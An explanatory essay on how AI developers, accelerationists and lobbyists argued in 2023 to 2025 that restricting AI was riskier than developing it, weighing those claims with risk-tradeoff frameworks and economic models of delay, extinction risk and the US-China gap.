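# How AI developers and accelerationists argued that restricting AI was the greater risk, 2023 to 2025

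## What a risk-risk argument is, and what would count as evidence for one

Between 2023 and 2025, while governments in Europe and the United States were writing their first AI laws, many AI developers, investors and lobbyists argued that restricting the technology was more dangerous than developing it. They said delay would lead to deaths, give China the lead, make AI less safe or stifle innovation. Critics answered that tobacco and oil companies had once argued the same way. Arguments of this kind are much older than AI. Scholars of regulation call them risk-risk arguments and have disagreed since the 1980s about when to believe them.

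Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, gave an example in April 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, had just published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of any system more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Schmidt opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). In the same interview he said that the concerns about AI "could be understated", that large models behaved in ways nobody understood, and that companies might end up in "a race to the bottom". He therefore accepted the danger that the pause was meant to prevent, but argued that the pause would cause another harm. In the remarks that Prakash quotes, he did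 not estimate how much China would gain in six months or compare that gain with the dangers he had just described. He then chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organisation devoted to American competitiveness in AI, according to PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Says Industry Must Develop AI ‘Guardrails’*.

The terms for analyzing such a remark come from environmental and health policy. In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) collected case studies of public measures that reduced one danger and created another. In their terms, the *target risk* is the danger a measure is meant to reduce, and the *countervailing risk* is the chance of a bad outcome that the measure itself causes. A risk-risk argument is an argument that a measure against one risk creates or worsens another, which people must weigh against the first. For Schmidt, the target risk was AI that nobody understands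 or controls, and the countervailing risk was a Chinese lead.

Graham and Wiener also sorted countervailing risks by whether they are of the same type as the target risk and whether they fall on the same people. *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, by Rascoff and Revesz, reproduces their grid. If a restriction on AI makes AI itself less safe, the same people suffer more of the same harm (a "risk offset", in Graham and Wiener's terms), and in principle one can subtract the added harm from the harm prevented. If a restriction delays a cure, the harm is of a different kind and falls on patients, who may not be the people the restriction protects ("risk transformation"). Subtraction is then not enough, because somebody has to decide how much one group's loss counts against another's.

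### Wildavsky and Sunstein

Much of what speakers said about AI draws on two older lines of thought. One is the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's view that safety comes from trial and error. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to *American Scientist* written just after that year's accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued that the first models of anything are unreliable and that people make them safe by running them, seeing what breaks and repairing it. Fewer trials leave fewer mistakes to learn from and more errors uncorrected. In his view, anyone required to prove in advance that no harm will occur must rule out one hypothetical disaster after another, a test the steam engine would have failed. He contrasted *anticipation*, which means preventing harms before they happen, with *resilience*, the capacity to recover from them afterwards, and warned that a society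 can use up on anticipation the resources it will need for resilience. But he wanted a balance, and would still have guarded against the most likely or most dangerous harms. *Searching for Safety* likewise allowed that society should sometimes try to prevent harm on a large scale. Much of the AI dispute concerns harms that this concession might cover. Trial and error requires that someone be left to notice the error and correct it, so a person who thinks advanced AI could do irreversible damage can agree with Wildavsky about steam engines and still want a pause.

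The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticized the precautionary principle, the rule that a serious possible harm justifies protective action before anyone has proved it. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepted weak versions, on which a lack of certainty is no excuse for doing nothing. He objected to a strong version, which calls for regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even on speculative evidence and at high cost. He argued that this version forbids both action and inaction, since either may cause harm, and so "leads in no direction at all". For example, long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from patients who need them, and a ban on nuclear power removes the risk of a reactor accident but leads a country to burn more coal. Sunstein thought people find the principle usable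 only because they focus on one risk and overlook the others. *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, by Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, defends the principle against several standard complaints, including that it increases risk-taking. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, instead proved impossibility results for two plausible formulations, which show how hard it is to reconcile the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

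Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle applies to opponents of regulation as well as supporters. The chance that a six-month pause gives China a decisive lead is also a possible harm based on thin evidence, and a speaker who treats it as reason enough to reject the pause has applied the same principle to the law instead of the technology. The alternative is to compare the risks, however roughly. As Wiener (1998) wrote in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, "Not to compare is to compare arbitrarily".

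### The comparison as a formula

Risk managers commonly define a risk as the probability of an event combined with its consequence, a definition that Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend for disputes about AI. Wiener proposes that regulators maximise the reduction in the target risk minus the increase in countervailing risks. Put the two together, add what the measure costs to run, and a restriction is worth having if

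(fall in probability of the target harm × its size) > (rise in probability of the countervailing harm × its size) + direct costs

The direct costs are mostly compliance costs, meaning the money, staff time or delay a firm incurs to meet a legal rule. Wiener insists on keeping them apart from countervailing risk, but speakers on AI often treat the two as the same. Energy-efficient houses save money but can trap polluted air indoors, while a very expensive measure may have no dangerous side effects. The claim that an AI law makes anybody less safe therefore needs evidence beyond its high cost to a small company.

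Suppose, using invented numbers, that a licensing rule lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill a million people from 1.0 to 0.8 per cent. That avoids 2,000 expected deaths. Suppose the rule also slows domestic developers, and so raises by one percentage point the chance that a stronger rival starts a war that kills 100,000 people. That adds 1,000 expected deaths. If the burden of compliance and enforcement is equivalent to another 200 deaths, the rule prevents more harm than it causes, by 2,000 to 1,200. But if the rule raises the chance of war by three percentage points instead of one, the harm it causes rises to 3,200, which is more than it prevents.

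The break-even point is a rise of 1.8 points in the chance of a war, and nobody can measure whether the rule would raise that chance by one point or three. Two honest people could therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and about the rule's other downsides, and still vote opposite ways. The estimate of the rule's benefit is no more certain. If the rule cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.4 points instead of 0.2, its benefit would again exceed its harm, by 4,000 to 3,200.

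The left-hand side of the formula should include a restriction's good side effects. Rascoff and Revesz complain that analysts of risk tradeoffs count only the bad ones, which biases them against regulation. Their example is a stricter American standard for carbon monoxide in car exhaust, which reduced air pollution as intended and also cut deaths from carbon monoxide accidents and suicides. A restriction can also pass the test and still be worse than another that passes by more, which is why Wiener treats doing more good than harm as necessary but insufficient. Even if a six-month pause fails the test, a duty to report accidents might pass it.

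### Four questions

Each term in the formula is a place where a risk-risk argument can go wrong, and four questions follow from it.

1. *Does this particular restriction cause the countervailing harm?* Removing chlorine from drinking water to prevent cancer lets microbes survive, and the link is direct. Other links run through a chain of people's decisions. Opponents of an American fuel-economy standard argued in court that it would make large cars dearer, that buyers would then keep old cars or choose small ones, and that more of them would die in crashes. Schmidt's argument has a chain of the same sort: American laboratories stop, Chinese ones carry on, six months is enough to matter, and China uses the advantage to do harm. Give each of those four steps a 70 per cent chance (invented again) and the whole chain has a chance of about 24 per cent.

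2. *How large is the effect?* What counts is the increment. Critics of toxic-waste clean-ups pointed to the workers who get hurt doing them, but Wiener notes that the proper figure is the extra risk over whatever those workers would have faced in other jobs. In the same way, the cost of a pause is whatever it adds to the progress China would have made anyway.

3. *Does the speaker compare it with the harm avoided?* By the US government's count in 1997, which Wiener cites, passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, while driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers. Someone who mentions only the 32 children has told the truth and left out most of what a regulator needs to know.

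4. *What evidence would change the speaker's mind?* When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its limits on ground-level ozone in the 1990s, opponents told a federal court that ozone screens out ultraviolet light, so that less of it would mean more skin cancer and cataracts. The court ordered the agency to look. In 2001 the EPA proposed an answer, that the harm was negligible beside the health benefits of cleaner air, and two economists replied that it had given the science too little weight, as Rascoff and Revesz recount. The quarrel went on, but it had become a quarrel about numbers that could have come out either way. A speaker who would oppose every restriction whatever the numbers turned out to be is not really making a risk-risk argument.

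Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008), in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, reviewed numerous alleged risk-risk tradeoffs in environmental and health policy and judged that only a small number were real. In many of the others, a safer alternative had been available when officials made the decision, and in some the countervailing harm never appeared. Graham and Wiener contested this in the same issue, in their rejoinder *Empirical evidence for risk-risk tradeoffs*. Ten years earlier, Wiener had warned that some claimed tradeoffs were "no doubt exaggerated", while maintaining that countervailing risks are everywhere. None of these cases concerned AI, so they give a reason to ask the four questions about AI but don't answer them.

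### Three grades of support

Claims fall into three grades: *asserted*, when the speaker gives no evidence; *modelled*, when the claim follows from assumptions or an analogy; and *measured*, when someone has observed the effect in data. Schmidt's remark about China was asserted. The fuel-economy argument, as described above, was modelled, because it relies on assumptions about how prices affect purchases and how purchases affect crashes. The airbag deaths were measured, but the number of lives saved is partly an estimate, because nobody can observe how the same crash would have ended without the airbag.

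A grade applies only to the link in the argument that the evidence addresses. Good data on how many chips Chinese companies own would not measure how a pause in California would affect them. A low grade does not make a claim false, since many assertions are true, and a measured effect may still be tiny. The grades also apply to the target risk, which is a difficulty for advocates of restriction because estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are modelled at best. Wiener cites a complaint that regulators accept flimsy evidence for the risk they are fighting but demand hard proof of the side effects. Opponents of regulation can make the reverse mistake by accepting flimsy evidence of side effects and demanding hard proof of the target risk.

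### Who made the argument, and about which measures

Three groups made the argument most often. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and their chief executives spoke for them in interviews, essays and hearings. Accelerationists want people to develop AI as fast as possible. Their best-known group calls itself "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote the most widely read accelerationist essays. Lobbyists argue for the companies and trade associations that pay them. The groups are not sharply divided, and Schmidt, a former chief executive at the head of a competitiveness organisation, fits none of them exactly. All of them had interests at stake. The economist Albert Hirschman counted warnings of perverse effects among the stock replies to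 any reform, but a stock reply can still be correct, and knowing a speaker's motive does not give a value for any term in the formula.

Most of the argument concerned one open letter and five pieces of legislation.

| Date | Measure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | The Future of Life Institute called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. |
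| August 2024 | EU AI Act | The European Union's general law on AI entered into force, with duties that apply in stages. |
| September 2024 | SB 1047 (California) | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. |
| May to July 2025 | Moratorium proposal (US Congress) | The House passed a ten-year bar on enforcing state AI laws; the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. |
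| September 2025 | SB 53 (California) | Newsom signed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. |
| December 2025 | RAISE Act (New York) | Governor Kathy Hochul signed a frontier-AI safety law after agreeing changes with legislators. |

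## The claim that delaying AI costs lives and growth

The most direct argument against slowing AI is that people will die waiting for it. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI would have prevented, had it not been suppressed, "a form of murder". He named car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire as causes of death that AI could fix. He did not estimate how many people AI would save or how long any proposed rule would delay it.

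Andreessen (2023) had described AI's benefits at greater length four months earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that human intelligence improves almost every outcome in life, including health and longevity, and that AI will improve those outcomes further by augmenting human intelligence. He foresaw faster productivity growth, new medicines, an AI collaborator for every scientist and eventually the cure of all diseases. He called developing AI "a moral obligation" and concluded that companies should build it "as fast and aggressively as they can". The essay does not count deaths from delay, and its section on the risk of going too slowly is about China.

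In the same essay, Andreessen complained that people who fear an AI catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say what would falsify their view. His own claim that "any deceleration" will cost lives has the same defect, because he did not say what observation would count against it. Taken literally, the claim covers even a rule that slows only the use of AI to write advertisements.

Andreessen argued that technology is the only perpetual source of growth, since population and natural resources both run into limits. He cited the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture about 2 per cent of its value and everyone else gets the rest. If AI follows that pattern, the public would bear most of the loss from a delay, and investors such as Andreessen, whose firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 according to TIME, would bear little of it. But the figure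 only describes how people shared the gains from past inventions, so it can't be used to estimate how much a given law would slow the next one.

### Effective accelerationism

404 Media reported that Andreessen put "e/acc" in his Twitter handle and linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders. The movement's founding texts, however, give quite different grounds for speed. The pseudonymous user Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Two months later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

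Effective accelerationists based their argument on physics. They argued that matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy and turn it into entropy, and that this tendency produced life, then intelligence, then capitalism. They also argued that competition among many different firms finds useful things better than a central planner can, because no planner can model such a chaotic system, and that regulation slows adaptation by reducing variety. They concluded that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

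The argument in the *Notes* does not involve patients who die for lack of a cure. The two writers declared "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expected intelligence to leave it behind to spread to the stars. Someone who believes that can still want cures, but would struggle to make human deaths the decisive reason for haste. The argument also moves from physics to ethics without justification, since even if the universe does favour civilisations that use more energy, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to help. A reader commenting under the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will feed the ecosystem, and asked whether anyone would find that persuasive. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the critic Molly White called the doctrine a thin philosophical veneer on the industry's old impulses.

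### Amodei's "compressed 21st century"

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the most detailed account of AI's benefits by any developer. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he assumed that somebody would build what he called powerful AI, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and asked what would happen to medicine over the next five to ten years.

He argued that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive most progress in biology, and that many of them could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggested to him that skill matters more than luck or money. He therefore thought that many more skilled researchers, even artificial ones, might raise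 the rate of discovery tenfold and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doubted that anyone could do a hundred years' work in a single year, because cells take time to grow and experiments have to be done in sequence. Clinical trials are slow as well, though he thought much of the delay came from testing drugs that barely work. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he thought they should have taken about two.

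Amodei called all of this guesswork and did not use it to argue against restricting AI. He wrote that he focused on the risks because they were all that stood between humanity and this future. If he is right, a catastrophe would also prevent the cures. But his estimate suggests how far a delay might set medicine back. If medicine advances at ten times its usual pace, a world that starts six months late will be about four and a half years of ordinary progress behind for as long as the fast period lasts.

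### What a delay would cost

The argument is that AI will prevent deaths and restrictions will delay AI, so restricting AI causes deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If AI eventually prevented 1 per cent of deaths, it would save about 600,000 lives a year, rounding the total to 60 million. A rule that delayed the whole process by six months would then result in 300,000 deaths that AI would have prevented, while a rule that caused no delay would result in none.

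| Delay the rule causes | Lives lost if AI would prevent 1% of deaths | Lives lost if AI would prevent 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One week | about 11,500 | about 580,000 |
| Six months | 300,000 | 15 million |

The same reasoning applies to growth. If an economy's annual growth rises from 2 per cent to 10 per cent six months late, its output is about 4 per cent lower at every later date than it would have been without the delay.

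The argument therefore depends on the length of the delay, which Andreessen did not give. The 2023 pause letter proposed six months. A law that requires developers to publish a safety framework specifies no pause, so anyone who claims it causes deaths has to show how many days it would delay medical research. Without that estimate, the charge of murder is only an assertion. The charge is also too broad, because if failing to bring forward a life-saving technology is murder, an investor who funds a game instead of a laboratory is also guilty.

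A reviewer for Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a deceleration of AI in science and medicine. The pause letter set its threshold at GPT-4, so it would not have affected a specialised tool such as AlphaFold, the protein-structure program whose creators won a Nobel Prize in 2024. This is a fair reply to Andreessen but a weaker one to Amodei, who expected the big gains to come from a general "virtual biologist" that plans and runs experiments rather than from programs that analyse data. If he is right, halting general models would delay medical progress.

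Even then, a delay in AI development may delay treatment by less time. If a drug goes straight from discovery into a five-year trial, discovering it six months later delays its sale by six months. But if promising drugs are already waiting for trial sites and volunteers, a later discovery may only shorten the queue. Andreessen himself named health care among the sectors most resistant to new technology, which suggests that some of the time lost by delaying AI would have been lost anyway to slow adoption in hospitals.

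The premise that AI will prevent deaths has better support than the premise that a particular restriction causes a particular delay, which was only asserted. Measurements of AlphaFold show that AI can speed up a step in biological research. The number of deaths that such steps would prevent is modelled, and Bostrom was still assuming it in 2026.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses firmer data to value a year's delay, though for science in general. It weighs the benefits of an extra year of science against the risk that future technology may enable a biological catastrophe. World life expectancy had been rising by about 0.34 years annually for decades, so if science produced all of that gain, losing a year of it would shorten each person's life by about four months. The paper also assumes that an extra year of science raises incomes by 0.25 per cent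 in every later year. These benefits outweigh the added chance of dying in a catastrophe as long as a year of science puts less than about 0.2 per cent of future well-being at risk per year. Optimists and pessimists about AI could both use that threshold, but would disagree about whether the risk from AI falls below it.

For AI, the equivalent threshold is low if the catastrophe is human extinction. With 8 billion people alive, a pause that leads to 300,000 deaths would save as many lives as it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 27,000. If it leads to 15 million deaths, it has to lower the chance by about 1 in 530. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, but they illustrate how small a reduction in risk would offset the deaths.

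### The drug lag

The argument that people die when caution delays a useful technology comes from a dispute about medicines that began half a century ago. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman examined a 1962 American law passed after the thalidomide disaster. It made drug companies prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug worked, whereas earlier law had required only evidence of safety. Peltzman used the years before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. The actual number was less than half of that, and he concluded that patients had lost much more from the lack of new drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. At about the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many medicines had reached British patients years before Americans, a gap that became known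 as the drug lag. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that new drugs had become scarcer in Britain too, so the American law could explain only part of the decline in the United States.

Drug regulators have reason to be too cautious. If they approve a harmful drug, they face its victims, but people who die because a good drug came late seldom know that the delay was the cause. The comparison with AI holds in this important respect, since officials in charge of AI could become too cautious for the same reason.

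The comparison between drug regulation and AI regulation fails in other respects. Wardell could point to particular medicines that British doctors were already prescribing, whereas the cures in Andreessen's manifesto did not exist. The 1962 law made every new drug wait for a licence, but a duty to publish a safety framework doesn't make developers wait for approval. A bad drug harms the people who take it until the regulator withdraws it, while an AI system that escaped control could harm people who never used it, and there might be nobody able to withdraw it. An AI-designed drug would also still need FDA approval, so someone mainly concerned about deaths from delay might do more good by speeding up drug trials than by opposing AI laws.

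### Jones's model: how much risk is progress worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones made the comparison of risks that Andreessen had left out. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, he asked how large a chance of extinction a society should accept in return for AI's benefits.

In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year for as long as people use it, and each year of use carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. It is worth continuing until

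value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

Americans today value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so the left side is roughly 6. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the right side is 10, and the AI is worth running until the value of a year of life rises to 10 times yearly consumption. If the risk is 2 per cent, the right side is 5, and the AI is never worth starting. Jones said he had made up both risk figures.

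How long to run the AI at a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people, which economists measure with a risk aversion parameter, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. The value of life then rises slowly, and the best policy is to run the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and humanity has taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, consumption can improve a life only up to a limit, and the best policy is to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a 4 per cent cumulative chance of extinction. People who are already comfortable have more to lose than to gain, and Jones noted that the poor might reasonably accept gambles that the rich would refuse.

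His second model adds medical advances that lower the death rate. In it, society chooses once between adopting AI, with a one-off risk of extinction, and doing without it permanently. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking. "Death rate halved" means that yearly mortality falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth only | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption only | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
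|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only a few per cent, while longer life justifies a risk of more than 25 per cent, because years of life gained and years of life lost are in the same units. Andreessen's argument about lives is therefore much stronger than his argument about growth, provided that AI halves the death rate, as Jones assumed.

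In that model, the alternative to AI is never having it, so those percentages do not apply to a pause. In the same equations, with γ at 2 and the death rate halved, a six-month wait reduces total welfare by about 0.3 per cent, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about a third of a percentage point. A society could sensibly accept a 20 per cent risk rather than give up AI for good, and still wait six months to reduce the risk to 19 per cent.

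Jones acknowledged that waiting for AI to become safer might be best and that he had not modelled it. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024). In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, which had found a local optimum instead of the best option overall. The corrected version shows that some pauses are worthwhile.

### Bostrom on when to launch

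Bostrom had warned of human extinction for two decades, so his 2026 paper surprised many readers. He compares superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for ageing and disease, which are fatal if untreated. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. They would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Under that assumption, launching it at once raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everybody is below 97 per cent, since 3 per cent of 1,400 is about 40.

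That result depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent. The calculation also counts only average years of life among people now living, and it assumes that the choice is now or never.

Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while researchers make AI safer. Each year of waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe, but some people die who would have lived to benefit. Suppose the risk starts at 40 per cent, safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and one person in forty dies annually. At first, a year of waiting lowers the risk by about four percentage points, while deaths during that year lower the average person's chance of living to benefit by about one and a half points. The two effects become equal when the risk has fallen to about 20 per cent, after about seven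 years. This is in line with Bostrom's finding that the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years. When the initial risk is low, he generally favours launching at once. When safety work achieves almost nothing, the choice is between launching at once and, if the risk is high enough, never launching.

Accelerationists can quote the 97 per cent figure from Bostrom's paper, but the paper also supports delays much longer than six months if AI is dangerous and researchers use the time well. For many settings, Bostrom would develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

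### Later generations and irreversible loss

Bostrom counted only people who are alive now. In a note introducing the paper online, he said that he had set aside an analysis covering future people, and that anyone deciding what is best overall would have to weigh other important factors. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thought this omission inexcusable given how much Bostrom's earlier work had emphasized the distant future. Bostrom's paper cites his own 2003 argument that, from an impersonal point of view, even very long delays can be right if they reduce the risk of extinction.

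In Jones's model, giving more weight to future people can favour either caution or risk-taking, depending on whether AI lowers the death rate. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, the extra weight cut the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI left the death rate unchanged. If AI halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from 30 to 91 per cent, because later generations would live longer too. But this again assumes that a society that declines AI today never gets it. If AI's cures instead arrive six months late, the people who die in those six months miss them, while almost everyone born afterwards still benefits, which none of them would if humanity went extinct.

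A patient's death during a pause is also irreversible, but the survivors can end the pause if it turns out to be a mistake. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, whose 2023 work Jones cites, showed that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology when some of its harms cannot be undone.

Häggström also objected that surgeons get their patients' consent before operating, a point that no change to the numbers would answer. He thought most people would be appalled by the offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everybody in 2030, and he wanted a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. A defender of speed could reply that nobody asks the dying to consent to a pause either, but a pause leaves them with the risks they already had, while a launch would impose a new one on everyone.

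## The claim that restraint lets China win

Andreessen thought the worst danger of delay was that China would come to dominate AI. He called this "the single greatest risk of AI" in *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm, a16z, published in June 2023. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party wants to use AI to control its own population and intends to spread that system wherever it builds 5G networks, lends money or offers a popular app like TikTok. He proposed winning the race outright, a strategy he credited to Ronald Reagan in the Cold War, and said the West should drive AI into its economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can".

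Andreessen directed this argument at what he called panics over killer AI, lost jobs and inequality, and at the idea of banning AI, which he thought would require a world government watching every computer, rather than at any particular law. A month later, he predicted on a podcast that China would give other rulers the means to run "a perpetual A.I.-enforced authoritarian state" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says A.I. could eliminate the need for labor*). He also complained on the podcast that Washington habitually attacked American technology companies.

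On Joe Rogan's podcast that July, Andreessen described how mentioning China changed his meetings in Washington. *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’* (Mollman, 2023) quotes him on two conversations with the "exact same person". In one, officials dislike the technology companies and want to damage them, but in the other, after somebody mentions China, they want American companies to succeed. Andreessen hoped this meant people would start to think beyond their own borders. But the officials he described changed their minds about the companies without anyone working out whether a given rule would help China.

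### Altman and Vance

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made this claim in a *Washington Post* article in July 2024. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would lead in AI or authoritarian governments would, and that there was "no third option". He warned that the American lead was "far from guaranteed" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). If authoritarian governments took the lead, he expected them to make American companies hand over user data, to spy on their own citizens in new ways and to build better cyberweapons.

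Altman's article did not oppose any specific law. According to Axios (2024), which interviewed him the day before the article appeared, he wanted stronger security at AI companies, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on chip exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model. Export rules and an international agency would restrict AI companies. Even so, GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* found an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. In March 2025, OpenAI used the argument against state AI laws in a submission to the White House.

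JD Vance, the American vice president, told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity and not safety. He said excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", and that the future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he named two European Union laws, neither of which is about dangerous AI: the Digital Services Act, which governs online content, and the GDPR, a data-protection law that he said buried small firms in legal costs. He later accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance, and promised to keep American AI and chips from them. He never mentioned China, but The Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open Forward Looking AI Agenda* (2025), an approving commentary, took Beijing to be the target.

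Vance did not explain how the two halves of the speech fit together. If China gets American AI by stealing it, better security would do more to preserve the American lead than fewer rules would, and a law may be needed to make companies improve their security. All three men asserted that restriction would help China, but none estimated how much any restriction would change China's position.

### What has to be true

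In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. He finds that it depends on three premises.

- A burst of speed produces a lead that rivals cannot soon close.
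- Rules slow the leading country enough to matter in the race.
- Reaching the frontier first, with few safeguards, makes a country safer on balance.

Abiri thinks all three are false. The evidence is less one-sided than that, particularly on the first premise.

### Whether a lead lasts

His main evidence comes from Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two unnamed models, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 per cent in January 2024 and by 1.7 per cent in February 2025. More recently, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model whose weights anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The research group Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months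 behind on cyber*, found a larger gap in cybersecurity. Both compared open models with closed ones, but the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the figures also roughly describe the gap between the two countries.

| Measure | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | January 2024 to February 2025 | fell from 9.3% to 1.7% |
| MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) | end of 2023 to end of 2024 | fell from 17.5 to 0.3 points |
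| MATH (competition problems) | end of 2023 to end of 2024 | fell from 24.3 to 1.6 points |
| Cybersecurity ability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability | December 2026 | about 3 months |

The first three rows probably exaggerate how far China had caught up. By the end of 2024 the best models answered about nine in ten MMLU questions correctly, so the leaders had little room to improve and the gap was bound to narrow. Votes on everyday questions also tend not to show differences on hard ones. The figures in months avoid that problem but cover only released models, and the leading American companies had stronger unreleased ones.

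Abiri concludes from the early figures that rivals will catch up before any winner can use its advantage. But nearly two years after the gap on Chatbot Arena fell to 1.7 per cent, American models were still ahead. Any one model's advantage lasts only months, as Abiri says, but a country that keeps producing new models can stay a few months ahead for years.

China has stayed close with far fewer chips. Abiri puts American AI computing capacity in 2025 at about ten times China's, and private investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

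Abiri attributes the small gap in models to how fast knowledge spreads and costs fall. Matching OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020, the year it was released, and $450,000 two years later. Developers openly released about two thirds of the large general-purpose models of 2023. Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, and an intruder stole details of OpenAI's technology the same year. Researchers also take what they know from one employer to the next, and 47 per cent of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China.

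A small lead is also easier to lose, which supports the case against a unilateral pause. Suppose American developers are three months ahead and stop for six. If Chinese developers continue at the same pace, they finish three months ahead. But part of their pace comes from following, and Abiri cites philosophers who argue that it is harder to push the frontier forward than to catch up with it. If Chinese progress halved once there was nobody left to follow, China would finish only six weeks ahead. If it depended entirely on copying, China would draw level and stop there. The case against a unilateral pause therefore depends on how much Chinese progress would slow without a leader to follow, which nobody knows.

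Measurements show that the United States has kept a small lead over China in AI. The claim that deregulation could make that lead lasting is only an assertion, and the record so far gives no sign that it would, since ten times the computing power has not done so either.

### Whether rules slow the leader

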